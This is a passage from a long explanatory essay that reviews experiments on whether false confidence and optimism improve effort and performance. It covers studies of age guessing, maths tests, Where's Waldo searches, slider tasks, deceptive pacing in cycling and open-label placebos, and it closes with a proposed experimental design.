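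The argument depends on permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational conclusion. Morton and Paul say that in such cases a person may use the standard of evidence that best protects her projects. They don't rely on self-fulfilling belief, because believing that you will get a PhD is rarely enough to get you one. They make an exception for public speaking, where they think confidence is most of what a speaker needs.

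Morton and Paul argue that this doesn't justify stubbornness. The higher standard applies only to new evidence, they reply, so nobody can make an absurd ambition reasonable by committing to it. For example, an adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes already has compelling evidence that she won't become a world-class runner. Morton and Paul also think people with little money should often stay sensitive to bad news. A student who persists with a course and fails it might lose his funding and have to leave college.

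An invented example shows what a committed student could gain and lose. Suppose that 60 of every 100 PhD students will finish if they keep going, and the other 40 never will. Those who can finish do badly on 30% of early tests, and the others do badly on 60%. An onlooker who knows these figures would lower their estimate of a student's chance of finishing from 60% to 43% after one bad result, 27% after two and 16% after three. The committed student keeps their own estimate at 60% until the third bad result, then lowers it to 16%.

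If everyone who failed the first test left, the programme would lose 18 of the 60 students who could have finished and 24 of the 40 who couldn't. If students left only after failing the first three tests, it would lose about 2 of the first group and 9 of the second. Waiting keeps about 16 more students who will finish and 15 more who won't. That may be worthwhile for students with savings but not for those without.

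The gain, however, comes from waiting, not from believing 60% in the meantime. A student who knew that her chance had fallen to 27% could also wait for the third test. Morton and Paul worry that she would seem unreasonably obstinate to herself if she believed that another career was more promising. But if the degree is valuable enough to make waiting the best policy, another term is worthwhile even at a 27% chance. If it isn't, believing 60% will mislead her into staying.

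Morton and Paul's view is more persuasive when nobody can say how much a setback should count. A novelist with ten rejections has no statistics to consult, and an onlooker who puts her chance at 5% may have no better grounds than she has for 15%. Even then, her commitment changes how she treats the evidence. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that their view has trouble connecting how a person reasons before she commits herself with how she reasons afterwards. A bad exam could justify a student in dropping physics on Monday, but not on Tuesday, after she has chosen it. Morton and Paul accept this, because on Monday she had no commitment to protect.

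### How to recognise a threshold

Whether confidence can be both high and accurate on a real task depends on how it affects the chance of success. To test this, an experimenter would have to raise or lower people's confidence at random and compare their success rates with the rates they expected. Observing that confident people succeed more often isn't enough, since they may be more able.

On the sloping task, people who are 20% confident would succeed 30% of the time, and people who are 80% confident would succeed 60% of the time. On the threshold task, those rates would be 10% and 80%. If the experimenter raises people's confidence to 80% and they then succeed 80% of the time, their confidence has made itself true. If they do better than before but still fall short of 80%, as on the sloping task, their confidence has helped them without making itself true.

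This test is demanding because 0.1 and 0.8 can both be accurate only if raising confidence by 70 percentage points also raises the chance of success by 70 points. Suppose an experiment raised confidence by 30 points and the chance of success by 5. If success never becomes less likely as confidence rises, any two accurate confidence levels within that 30-point range could be at most 5 points apart.

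Group averages can hide thresholds, though. Suppose everyone's chance of success jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 at some level of confidence, and those levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the group. The group's average success rate at confidence c will then be 0.1 + 0.7c. That is a straight line with one accurate level of confidence, at about 0.33, even though no individual's chance rises gradually. To find the jumps, the experimenter would have to test the same people repeatedly at different levels of confidence.

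The experimenter also has to make sure that everyone attempts the task. Suppose a writer has an 80% chance of winning a prize if she enters, but enters only if she thinks she will probably win. She can accurately predict either that she won't win, because she won't enter, or that she has an 80% chance, because she will. She can get past this apparent threshold without believing anything ahead of the evidence, by considering what her chance would be if she entered, which is 80% whatever she feels.

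A threshold is real only if confidence affects the attempt itself or the people who judge it. Reaber imagines asking out a classmate, Laila, who can tell from your manner whether you expect her to say yes and says yes only if you do. An investor who backs only founders who seem to believe in their companies would create a similar threshold, unless founders could learn to fake confidence.

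## Whether raised confidence improves performance or only persistence

Students who expect high marks usually get better marks than other students, but that may be only because they know the subject better. Suppose half a class knows enough to score 80%, the other half knows enough to score only 40%, and all of them predict their own marks correctly. The confident half would score twice as well even if confidence had no effect on anyone's mark.

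To find out whether confidence itself improves performance, an experimenter has to vary it at random. If she tossed a coin for each student and told those who got heads to expect a high mark, both groups would average about the same mark unless the news affected their work. People who think false confidence is useful should expect the encouraged group to score higher, while their critics should expect it, at most, to keep going for longer.

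### Confidence and test scores

Tenney and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind. In the first, 102 people guessed the ages of people in five photographs. The researchers then told some of them that, judging by this practice round, they would get 70% of the answers right on the real test, and told the others 30%. A computer had picked the figure at random. The real test had ten photographs, and a guess counted as correct if it was within three years. Each correct answer gave the person a chance to win $50.

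Another 48 people predicted how the two groups would score. They knew the groups were equally able and only the message differed, and they could win money for accurate predictions.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with maths questions, twice online and once in a laboratory. In the table, the first number in each pair is for people told to expect 70%, and the second is for people told to expect 30%.

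| Test | Score they expected (%) | Score they got (%) | Score onlookers predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 65.8 / 43.9 | 42.7 / 39.4 | 60.7 / 46.5 |
| Maths, online | 68.4 / 46.5 | 45.3 / 44.0 | 67.3 / 54.9 |
| Maths, in a laboratory | 70.4 / 56.9 | 54.4 / 54.0 | 75.6 / 46.7 |
| Maths, online, second version | 64.1 / 48.4 | 38.4 / 45.0 | 64.7 / 50.1 |

In the first three tests, the more confident group did slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the fourth, the less confident group did significantly better. That group seems to have been better at maths from the start, by chance, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for scores on the practice questions.

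The first two tests come close to comparing false confidence with accuracy. People who heard "70%" overestimated their scores by about 23 points, while people who heard "30%" overestimated theirs by less than 5, but the first group did not perform detectably better.

A small improvement could still have gone undetected, since an experiment with one or two hundred people will usually miss a true difference of less than about eight points. Averaged across the four tests, with more weight on the more precise ones, the confident groups scored half a point lower, give or take three points. Without the fourth test, they scored two points higher, give or take about four. So confidence may have added a few points, which would matter to a student on the borderline of passing. But the messages had raised expectations by 14 to 22 points, so any gain in scores on these tests was far smaller than the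 gain in expectations.

### Searching for longer

The age and maths tests gave people little chance to persist, so Tenney and colleagues asked 310 people to find the hidden character in 12 pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, letting them give up on a picture whenever they liked. Beforehand, the researchers told some people that they would probably beat 75% of other searchers and told the others that they would probably finish in the bottom quarter.

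| | Told they were good at it | Told they were bad at it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent searching | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Minutes onlookers predicted | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| Waldos found, out of 12 | 5.57 | 5.29 |
| Waldos onlookers predicted | 8.14 | 6.08 |

The confident group searched 21% longer, a statistically significant difference. It also found 5% more Waldos, but that difference was not significant. Onlookers had expected confident people to search only 9% longer but find a third more Waldos.

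The less confident group found one Waldo for every 2.4 minutes of searching. The confident group searched for 2.6 minutes longer but found only 0.28 more Waldos, or about one for every nine extra minutes. That rate is imprecise, but the extra time was probably less productive than the rest. If it had been equally productive, the confident group would have found about 1.1 more Waldos, and the results make a gain of more than about 0.9 unlikely. This would make sense if people find the easy Waldos first and spend extra time on the hard ones.

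Naturally optimistic people also searched longer without finding significantly more. Fradera (2015), in *People are overly optimistic about the benefits of optimism*, concludes that someone who does badly on a test should think about what she knows and how she approached it, and worry less about her attitude.

These experiments have limits. The tasks took minutes, so nobody had time to acquire a skill by practising more. The prizes were small, and people's confidence came from a single message that they had little reason to care about. All the participants were in the United States, and Tenney and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Heine and others in which early success motivated North Americans more than early failure did, while early failure motivated Japanese participants more. No group had both accurate expectations and a larger reward, so the experiments can't show whether money would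 have kept people searching just as long.

### When people recommend optimism

Most people seem to think that optimism helps when someone needs motivation, but not when she has decisions to make. Tenney and colleagues asked 80 people to read about someone applying for an award, investing in a business, having heart surgery or hosting a party. They gave the character's true chance of success and asked what the character should believe it was. When the character needed motivation to work hard, people recommended overestimating the chance by about 8 points. When she had important decisions to make, such as how to plan the rest of her finances, the belief they recommended did not differ significantly from the truth. A second group, which estimated the true chance itself, recommended overestimating it by 13 points for motivation and again recommended accuracy for decisions.

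In a further experiment, people estimated how much optimism would improve a character's chance of success. If she had a 70% chance but believed it was 85%, they thought her real chance would rise by 3.4 points when her own actions affected the outcome, and by only 0.5 when she had little influence. So they thought optimism helped mainly through her actions. Even by their estimates, though, the character who believed 85% would still be more than 11 points too optimistic. They thought pessimism had a larger effect, with a belief of 55% lowering her chance by almost 10 points when she had influence.

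The popular belief that optimism improves performance is weak evidence that it does, because people overestimated its effect even when they had good information. Sixty new onlookers saw exactly how optimistic each group of age-guessers had been and still predicted a 14-point difference in scores. In another experiment, nine students estimated the maths scores of 99 people from facts such as their age, their practice score and how hard they found the test. The students gave about the right weight to most of these facts but too much to optimism. Tenney and colleagues suspect that people see confident athletes and students succeed and give too much credit to their confidence, when both the confidence and the success often come from already having better chances.

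### Experiments in which confidence raised effort

Studies that measure effort find more benefit from confidence. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch found that it made people work harder, and so did Bruhin and colleagues in their experiment on teams. After the easy or hard quiz, their 240 participants worked in pairs on a computer game, catching falling balls with a tray. Each click to move the tray cost money. A player with a higher quiz rank earned more for the team from each catch, but nobody knew their own rank. Quiz knowledge doesn't help anyone catch balls, so confidence could change how hard people chose to work without changing their skill at the game.

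People who took the easy quiz overestimated their rank by 1.2 places out of 12 and clicked 24.4 times per round. People who took the hard quiz underestimated their rank by about half a place and clicked 20.1 times. Part of this 21% difference may therefore come from underconfident people working too little. Mood explains little of it, because when researchers ran extra sessions and told players before they started how much their catches were really worth, the easy quiz raised effort by only 8.5%, which was not significant.

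As in the search for Waldo, results rose much less than effort. The easy-quiz group caught 4.8% more balls, and its teams earned 6.4% more, but neither difference was statistically significant. Bruhin and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for members' actual ranks, teams whose members were more overconfident earned significantly more, mainly when the overconfident player was the lower-ranked of the two. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups, because overconfident people may differ from others in ways that also affect how they play.

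In the same analysis, a player's own earnings rose with slight overconfidence and fell with greater overconfidence, as the theory predicts, but this pattern was not statistically significant after controlling for factors such as age, gender and attitude to risk. *Overconfidence, Effort, and Investment* reports Pikulina's experiments with finance professionals and students, in which strongly overconfident people put in too much effort, underconfident people too little, and moderately overconfident people about the right amount.

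The effect of confidence also depends on what a person is confident about. Barron and Gravert cite a 2018 experiment by Mira Fischer and Dirk Sliwka, who used feedback to separately change people's confidence in what they already knew and in their ability to learn. Confidence in their ability to learn increased people's motivation to study, but confidence in their existing knowledge could reduce it.

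Overconfidence can make a student study more or less, depending on what she overrates. Suppose she knows half the material for an exam and an hour's study teaches her a fifth of what she doesn't know. Another hour will raise her score by 10 points. If she wrongly thinks she learns three tenths of the remaining material in an hour, she will expect to gain 15 points and may study longer. If she wrongly thinks she already knows 70% of the material, she will expect to gain only 6 points and may stop.

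### Confidence and performance over time

Bandura argued that people with higher self-efficacy start tasks more readily, try harder and persist for longer, and so perform better. Many studies comparing different people find that self-efficacy and performance are correlated, but differences in ability could explain this, since able people have good reason to be confident. Some psychologists have therefore followed the same people over time to see whether they perform better after becoming more confident than usual.

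The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver and his colleagues studied students who played a logic game repeatedly, in work published in 2001 and 2002. A player who felt more capable than usual tended to do worse in the next game. In one experiment, the researchers raised some players' self-efficacy, and those players then did worse. This is probably because someone who feels sure of solving a puzzle checks her reasoning less carefully, which resembles the coasting that Bénabou and Tirole describe.

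Later studies supported parts of this finding. *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance* (2006) reports that people practising an air traffic control task also did worse when their confidence at it was higher than usual. *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006), which covers students' exams and a computerised learning task, found that better performance raised self-efficacy, but higher self-efficacy did not improve performance.

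*A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain* (Sitzmann and Yeo, 2013) combined studies of this kind. It compared how well a person's self-efficacy predicted her later performance with how well her past performance predicted her later self-efficacy.

| | Correlation | Correlation after removing the trend over time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy and later performance | .23 | .06 (not significant) |
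| Past performance and later self-efficacy | .40 | .30 |

The trend matters because people who practise usually become both better and more confident. Suppose a learner's confidence rises from 50 to 55 to 60 over three days, while her score rises from 40 to 45 to 50. Her confidence predicts her score perfectly, even if practice caused all of the improvement. To remove the trend, researchers test whether her score is above its own trend on days when her confidence is above its trend.

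Sitzmann and Yeo conclude that self-efficacy is mainly a product of past performance. Even in the conditions most favourable to Bandura, the correlation between self-efficacy and later performance was only .33. However, the correlation of .06 after adjusting for the learner's steady improvement could be too low. If growing confidence caused some of that improvement, the adjustment would remove that effect as well.

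### When overconfident people blame the task

Overconfidence can also reduce effort by changing what people learn from failure. If a grant writer overrates her proposals, she will be surprised by how many fail, and she may conclude that the reviewers choose at random. She will then see little point in improving her work. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) shows mathematically that in many situations like this, the more experience an overconfident person gains, the further her view of her circumstances moves from the truth and the worse she performs.

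In *The Dark Side of Overconfidence*, Drobner and Orhun (2023) set out a plan to test this idea. Participants took an easy or a hard version of a logic quiz and estimated their chance of being in the top half of a group of four. Each then received a payment decision from two evaluators, without knowing which was which. One paid $2 only to participants in the top half, and the other tossed a coin to decide whether to pay $2.

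The researchers kept only the people whom one evaluator had paid and the other had not. Nobody can infer from this combination how well a person did, since someone in the top half is as likely to lose the coin toss as someone in the bottom half is to win it. These participants then decided how many of 25 short decoding tasks to do for the first evaluator. They would earn 10 cents for each correct answer if that evaluator was the one who paid for performance, and nothing otherwise.

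Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of being in the top half but believes it is 70%, and the first evaluator paid her nothing. She thinks an evaluator who rewarded performance would probably have paid her, so she puts the chance that her work will earn anything at 30%, instead of the 50% she would estimate with an accurate view of herself. Her overconfidence gives her a reason to stop early. If the first evaluator had paid her, she would have put the chance too high, at 70%.

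The completed study, with 2,011 participants, supported the prediction. Drobner (2025), in *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence*, reports that overconfident people blamed poor initial pay on a job that didn't reward effort, and then worked less. Underconfident people made the opposite mistake. He and Orhun released the study as a working paper, *Misguided Effort* (2025). It does not seem to have been published in a journal, since FernUni Schweiz's *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* lists journals for the two other studies in Drobner's doctoral project but not for this one. In August 2026, Drobner and Orhun registered a follow-up to test whether overconfident people correct their mistakes more than underconfident people do, because they choose jobs they think reward ability.

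A similar mistake can make an overconfident person give up on a hard problem. *The Discouraging Effect of Overconfidence* (Deck and Bregu, 2025) considers someone who doesn't know whether success is possible at all. Suppose a chemist thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain compound can be made. If it can, each attempt has a 30% chance of working. The table compares what she should expect with what she would expect if she overrated her skill and put that 30% chance at 60%.

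| Failed attempts so far | Chance the next attempt works, if she is accurate | The same chance, if she is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 12% | 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 4% |

Overconfidence makes the work look more promising at first, but a chemist who overestimates her skill will take two failures as strong evidence that the compound can't be made. If an attempt is worth making only when it has at least a 9% chance of success, she will stop after two failures, while an accurate chemist will try a third time. Deck and Bregu's laboratory experiment broadly supported the theory, although participants were generally too reluctant to keep trying. So false confidence increases persistence when people are sure that the task is possible and doubt only themselves, but not always when they also doubt the task.

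### Which tasks reward persistence

Persistence improves results most when later effort is about as productive as earlier effort. Someone who phones potential donors in random order is as likely to get a donation on the fiftieth call as on the fifth, so 20% more calls should bring in about 20% more donations. The grant writer's situation is similar if her sixth proposal is as good as her first. False confidence would then raise her output, although the extra work might not be worth it to her.

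On many tasks, extra effort produces less and less as people continue, as it probably did in the search for Waldo. Bruhin and colleagues' players could catch nearby balls with few clicks, so they used extra clicks on balls further away. In both experiments, about 20% more effort produced about 5% more output. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the prize, so nine more minutes of searching would make sense for a lost child but not for a cartoon character.

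Extra persistence helps least on a short test of what people already know, because someone who has never learned to solve an equation won't work it out by spending another minute on it. On an impossible task, all the extra time is wasted. Persistence may help more in endurance sports, because much of the skill lies in not slowing down, and researchers have tested false feedback on cyclists for that reason.

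These experiments barely test the most important case for defenders of false confidence, in which the extra persistence lasts for years. A child who wrongly thinks she is musical may keep practising and become a good musician over ten years, even if practising longer on a given afternoon doesn't improve how well she plays that day. Fischer and Sliwka's results suggest that believing she can learn quickly would help her more than believing she already plays well. To test whether such a belief improves playing, researchers would have to raise it in randomly chosen children and keep it raised for long enough for the practice to matter, while teachers, exam results and other children's playing gave them evidence of how good they really were.

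## Whether the benefit survives learning the truth

Suppose someone works hard because she overestimates her chances of success, and then she learns her real chances. If she keeps working just as hard, she no longer needs the false belief. If she slows down, the belief was sustaining some of her effort, though that effort may not have been worth her time. Few researchers have corrected a false belief about ability and then measured what people did next, and their results seem to conflict.

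### Telling people their real score

The clearest experiment is by Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch. In late 2016 they brought 180 people, mostly students, to a laboratory in Bonn and gave each 20 screens of 11 sliders. Participants had 55 seconds per screen to drag the sliders to the middle of their scales, and earned 5 cents for each one they placed almost exactly in the centre. The screen didn't show a slider's position as a number, so participants had to judge by eye and couldn't be sure how well they were doing.

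Everyone then estimated their own score by dividing 100 balls, each worth one percentage point of probability, among 11 ranges of possible scores. The more balls they put in the right range, the better their chance of a bonus. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch counted someone as overconfident only if the middle of their estimate was too high for luck to be a likely explanation. Even so, 166 of the 176 people they analysed were overconfident.

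A randomly chosen half of the participants then saw their real scores while the other half took a short break. Everyone could do up to 20 more screens for the same pay, and anyone who stopped early could go home sooner. These are the averages for the overconfident participants, 83 in each group.

| | Not told their score | Told their score |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the first part | 18% | 18% |
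| Success rate they believed they had | 50% | 51% |
| Screens they then chose to do | 16 | 13 |
| Success rate on those screens | 16% | 15% |
| Success rate they believed they had on those screens | 50% | 23% |

Learning the truth more than halved people's estimates and cut the number of screens they completed by about 19%. Because people were randomly assigned to see their score or not, the information must have caused the difference. It probably reduced their willingness to work by more than three screens, since about two thirds of those who weren't told completed the maximum of 20 and might have done more.

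People may have worked less because they were disappointed rather than because they expected to earn less. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch think disappointment played at most a small part. Among people with the same belief about their success rate, those who had seen their scores did not do significantly fewer screens. But that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect, and the researchers measured the beliefs after the work.

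The researchers also conclude that learning the truth made people work less carefully, since the success rate fell significantly only among those who were told. This evidence is weak, because the two groups' final success rates differed by only one percentage point.

### Whether the lost effort was a loss

Someone who thinks she places half the sliders correctly expects to earn about 27 cents from a screen. If she thinks she places 23% correctly, she expects about 13 cents, and at the 15% the informed group actually achieved, she would earn about 8. (These figures exclude a small bet on her score that came with each screen.) If she finds the work tedious enough to want at least 15 cents a screen, she should stop once she knows the truth, and until then she was earning less than she wanted for the work.

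Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch's effort model likewise implies that the overconfident people's extra work left them worse off. The uninformed group earned about 26 cents each from the sliders on the three extra screens, for nearly three minutes' work. Whether that was a good use of their time depends on what else they could have been doing.

A fall in effort doesn't by itself show that the truth harmed anyone. It did harm only if people who knew their real scores did less than they themselves thought worthwhile. If the informed group had planned 16 screens the day before and stopped at 13, the false belief would have been making up for weak willpower. If they had planned 13, they made a better decision. We can't tell which was the case because nobody asked them how many screens they planned to do.

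The result also doesn't count against the view that accurate beliefs can motivate just as well, because Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch didn't give people another motive, such as higher pay, to replace the false belief. Perhaps more surprisingly, people still did four fifths as much work even though they lost more than half of their confidence.

The slider task may also be a poor guide to beliefs that people care about, since few people take pride in centring a slider. Participants had almost no feedback and the task was harder than it looked, so guessing half was probably an ordinary error like those Moore and Healy describe on hard quizzes. Participants corrected most of this error after reading one page of results. Someone who has wrongly believed for years that she is a gifted musician may resist the truth for longer, and lose more of her drive if she accepts it.

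### Racing against a faster self

*Effects of Deception on Exercise Performance* (Stone, Thomas and colleagues, 2012) tested a different kind of deception on nine trained cyclists, who rode 4 km on a stationary bike as fast as they could. After a practice ride and a baseline ride, each cyclist raced twice against an on-screen rider that supposedly repeated the baseline ride. It did in one race, but in the other the researchers had secretly given it 2% more power.

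The cyclists averaged 361.6 seconds alone, 358.9 against the honest avatar and 355.4 against the faster one. Racing an avatar seems to have saved 2.7 seconds, and the deception a further 3.5 seconds, or about 1%. Practice explains some of the improvement over the solo ride, which always came first, but it is less likely to explain the difference between the two races because the researchers varied their order.

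But the deceptive avatar was also faster than the honest one, and people may ride harder against a faster opponent whether or not they know who it is. To separate the effect of the false belief from the effect of competition, a study needs some riders to race the same fast avatar while knowing the truth about it.

Jones, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Improvements in Cycling Time Trial Performance Are Not Sustained*, tested 17 trained cyclists over 16.1 km. Everyone rode alone twice, then raced an on-screen pacer set 2% faster than their better solo ride. Nine riders knew the pacer's true speed, while the other eight thought it was repeating their better solo ride. The researchers told the deceived riders the truth just before everyone's final solo ride.

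| Average time (minutes:seconds) | Riders who knew | Riders who were deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Best solo ride | 26:31 | 26:40 |
| Race against the pacer | 26:15 | 26:22 |
| Final solo ride | 26:40 | 26:34 |

The riders who knew the truth gained 16 seconds from the pacer and the deceived riders gained 18, so the false belief added almost nothing. The same team had found something similar in an earlier study of 20 riders, *Deception has no Acute or Residual Effect on Cycling Time Trial Performance* (Jones, Williams and colleagues, 2015). Riders who raced an accurate copy of their best ride gained 23 seconds, and riders who raced a secretly faster copy gained 19. The deceived riders also felt worse during the race and found it harder. *The Influence of Mid-Event Deception on Psychophysiological Status and Pacing* found that ten triathletes cycled about equally fast in the honest and deceptive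 conditions, and faster in both than at baseline.

These studies are very small, however. Judging by how much riders' times varied in the 2016 experiment, a comparison of eight riders with nine would miss an extra gain of 1%, the size Stone and colleagues found, more often than not. The evidence that competition helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that deception doesn't help.

It is also doubtful that the deception made riders more confident. Every 4 km, Jones and colleagues asked how sure they were that they could keep up their pace, and both groups were less sure with the pacer than without it. The deceived riders finished about 13 seconds behind what they believed was their own earlier ride. Because they overestimated that ride, they underestimated how well they were doing now. The grant writer's false confidence makes her work look more rewarding, but this deception made the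 riders feel they were falling short.

Stone and colleagues describe a simpler trick that comes closer to false confidence. In a 1979 experiment, Ness and Patton secretly rearranged the labels on a weight stack, and people lifted about 20 pounds more than they thought was their maximum. They underestimated the weight, so they were too optimistic about that particular lift.

False feedback can also spoil a performance. Stone and colleagues discuss an experiment by Micklewright and others in which cyclists rode two 20 km trials with a display that overstated their speed by 5%. When the display showed their true speed in a third trial, they set off at what they thought was their normal speed, couldn't keep it up, and slowed over the last seven kilometres. In *Exploring the performance reserve* (Stone, Thomas and colleagues, 2017), ten riders beat their baseline by about 1% against an avatar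 with 2% more power, but showed no reliable gain against one with 5% more. That fits the idea that only a small deception helps, although the riders' times in the two races did not differ significantly.

### What cyclists did once they knew

*Using Deception to Establish a Reproducible Improvement in 4-Km Cycling Time Trial Performance* (Shei, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the gain lasts after the deception ends. Fourteen trained cyclists rode a 4 km baseline, then raced an avatar that secretly had 2% more power than in their baseline ride. The researchers told them the truth 24 hours before they raced it again. The ten riders who had improved in the first race against the avatar kept their improvement in the second, with no detectable difference between the two races. The other four had not improved in the first race.

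This seems to be the opposite of what happened in Bonn, but no group had known the truth all along. The avatar was also still on the screen in the last race, so the riders had the same competition as before, and practice may have helped them. When Jones and colleagues took the pacer away, the gain disappeared. They conclude that the ten riders stayed fast because of the avatar, not because of anything the riders had learned about themselves.

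In a 2017 commentary on *Improvements in Cycling Time Trial Performance Are Not Sustained*, Shei, Adamic and others said they thought an avatar alone could not explain their own riders' 2.1% improvement, because an honest avatar had improved the performance of Stone's riders by only 1.0%. Stone's times put that improvement at 0.7%, and the 1.0% is the further gain from the deception. They also pointed out that Jones and colleagues had made their pacer 2% faster rather than 2% more powerful. Air resistance rises steeply with speed, so going 2% faster takes nearly 6% more power, and a deception that large may not work.

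The second point is a reasonable explanation of why deception added nothing in one study and something in another. It doesn't support the claim about learning the truth, because a 2.1% gain with the avatar present can't show how much would remain without it. Jones and colleagues' test was a little too strict, because they compared the final solo ride with the better of two earlier ones. A rider who hadn't changed would probably have appeared about five seconds slower.

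### Good news and bad news

The slider workers learned that they were much worse than they had thought, whereas the cyclists learned that they had ridden better than they had thought, since their opponent had been faster than the cyclists' own earlier rides.

| Who learned the truth | What it implied | What else changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 overconfident slider workers (Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch) | They were worse than they thought | Nothing | They did 19% fewer screens than people who weren't told |
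| 14 cyclists (Shei and colleagues) | They were better than they thought | Nothing | The ten who had improved kept their gain |
| 8 cyclists (Jones and colleagues) | They were better than they thought | The pacer was gone | They lost most of their gain |

The effort model predicts that people will slow down after bad news and keep going after good news, so the first two results don't conflict. Neither result shows whether a person who loses a flattering belief can keep up the effort it produced.

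The ten cyclists who kept their gain probably didn't lose a flattering belief. An avatar with 2% more power is only about 0.7% faster, so riders who improved by 2.1% must on average have beaten it. They were therefore right to think they had beaten their earlier ride. The belief that mattered for the next race was "I can ride this fast", which was true by then because they had just done it. Learning that the avatar had been faster than their earlier ride gave them no reason to doubt it.

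An agent might get the benefit without a lasting error if a false belief gets her through a first attempt and her success then gives her an accurate reason for confidence. This would work only on tasks where confidence can make the difference between success and failure, and the first attempt would still depend on the false belief. The four riders who didn't improve had no success to give them an accurate reason for confidence.

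Jones and colleagues' riders slowed down even though they heard much the same good news as Shei's. They may not have taken it in. Moments before they set off, the researchers told them only that the pacer had been 2% faster, and gave them no times. To work out that they had improved, the riders would have needed to estimate how far behind the pacer they had finished and compare that with how far ahead it should have been. Their confidence in the final ride was no higher than in their first solo rides.

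In another experiment, reported in *The Potential to Change Pacing and Performance During 4000-m Cycling Time Trials*, Davies, Clark and colleagues (2019) misled 15 cyclists about the air they were breathing. On one ride the cyclists breathed oxygen-rich air but thought it was normal, and on another they breathed normal air but thought it was rich in oxygen. The researchers then revealed the deception, so the cyclists learned that extra oxygen had contributed to one of their strong performances and that another had been entirely their own. When asked for a best effort on normal air, only the four who had done the trials in one particular order beat their earlier ride on normal air. With four orders and so few riders in each, that could easily be chance.

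The tasks also differed. The slider experiment measured persistence, since workers had to decide after every screen whether to continue, which is when an accurate estimate is most useful. The cycling experiments measured performance over a fixed distance that the cyclists had already committed to riding.

### Pills that people know are inert

Placebos offer another test of whether a benefit can outlast a false belief. An ordinary placebo, if it works, does so because the patient thinks it may contain a drug. A doctor giving an open-label placebo tells the patient that it contains no drug. In a trial summarised by Natural Medicine Journal (2024), an open-label placebo reduced patients' ratings of their chronic back pain by 0.61 points on a ten-point scale.

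Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, combined 60 randomised trials, with 4,648 participants, of placebos that people knew were placebos. On outcomes that people reported themselves, such as pain or distress, the placebos had an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, so the average person who took one did better than about 65% of people who didn't. On objective outcomes, such as physical measurements and behaviour, the effect was 0.09 standard deviations (about 54%), which was not statistically significant.

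Self-reports are a problem because participants know whether they got the pill. Those who took it may want to please the researchers, and those who got nothing may be disappointed and feel worse. Seven comparisons addressed the disappointment by giving the control group the same inert treatment with a technical explanation that gave them no reason to expect a benefit. The effect was 0.50, so disappointment can't explain all of the benefit, but the wish to please the researchers still might.

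Open-label placebos may still change more than what people say. Nearly all the objective outcomes came from trials with healthy people, who had less to gain, and only five came from patients. More recently, *Open-label placebos reduce hair cortisol concentrations and psychological distress* (Liedtke, Schaefer and Enge, 2026) reported a four-week trial with 134 students facing oral exams, in which the placebo lowered the amount of the stress hormone cortisol in their hair.

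*I put it in my head that the supplement would help me* (Saunders, Saito and colleagues, 2019) reports the trial closest to the question of effort, which again used cycling. In it, 28 trained female cyclists rode 1 km as fast as possible on two occasions. Before one ride, a medic in a lab coat spent about five minutes explaining to each cyclist that placebos can help even when people know what they are, then gave her two capsules of flour. Before the other ride, she sat quietly with the medic for 20 minutes.

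The cyclists averaged 103.6 seconds after the capsules and 104.4 seconds without them. Eleven improved by a meaningful amount, 13 stayed about the same and four got worse. The difference was barely statistically significant. The rider who improved most, by more than four seconds, was one of two who didn't believe the capsules were inert. Without her, the average gain would fall to about 0.6 seconds and probably no longer be significant. The sessions also differed in that only one included an encouraging talk.

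A small gain like this is hard to interpret because deceptive placebos don't always improve cycling. In *No Detectable Effect of Caffeine Expectancy Induced by a Placebo Capsule*, Valero, González-Mohíno and colleagues (2026) gave 19 cyclists an inert capsule and told them it was caffeine. The cyclists did no better than without it.

Even if open-label placebos work, they still involve belief. Most of these trials replace "this pill contains a drug" with "taking this pill will help me anyway", usually by telling people that placebos are powerful and that the body responds to them automatically. The effect was 0.38 in trials that included such a message and 0.11 in the few that didn't, although the difference was not statistically significant. The new belief may well be true, at least about how people will feel, and if so the patient gets some benefit from an accurate expectation. That is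 encouraging for anyone who wants the benefits of confidence without false beliefs, but the evidence is about treatments. A grant writer who learns that her chance is 40% would need some similarly truthful reason to expect her work to go well.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A better experiment could start from the slider task, without the 20-screen limit. It would hold the work, participants' ability and any competition constant, and vary only participants' beliefs and their other sources of motivation.

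| Group | Believed success rate | Pay per correct slider | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled | 50%, which is false | 5 cents | None |
| Corrected | Accurate, after first believing 50% | 5 cents | None |
| Corrected, with higher pay | Accurate, after first believing 50% | 11 cents | None |
| Corrected, with a commitment | Accurate, after first believing 50% | 5 cents | A target set the day before, with a deposit they lose if they miss it |
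| Never misled | Accurate from the start | 5 cents | None |

Someone who believes her success rate is 23% and gets 11 cents a slider expects about the same pay per screen as someone who believes it is 50% and gets 5 cents. If she then does as many screens as the misled group, higher pay has motivated her as much as the false belief motivated them. In Bonn, the informed group still overestimated its success rate by 8 points, so the experimenters would have to give people several rounds of feedback and check their beliefs both before and after the work. If the corrected group does fewer screens than the group that was never misled, the difference would show how much of the fall in effort comes from disappointment at hearing the truth.

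The experimenters would also ask everyone who knew the truth to say, a day in advance, how many screens they wanted to do. If the corrected group did as many as it had planned, it lost nothing by learning the truth, even if that number was small. If it did fewer, and the misled group did about as many as the corrected group had planned, false confidence was useful. The commitment group's results would then show whether people could do as many without being misled.

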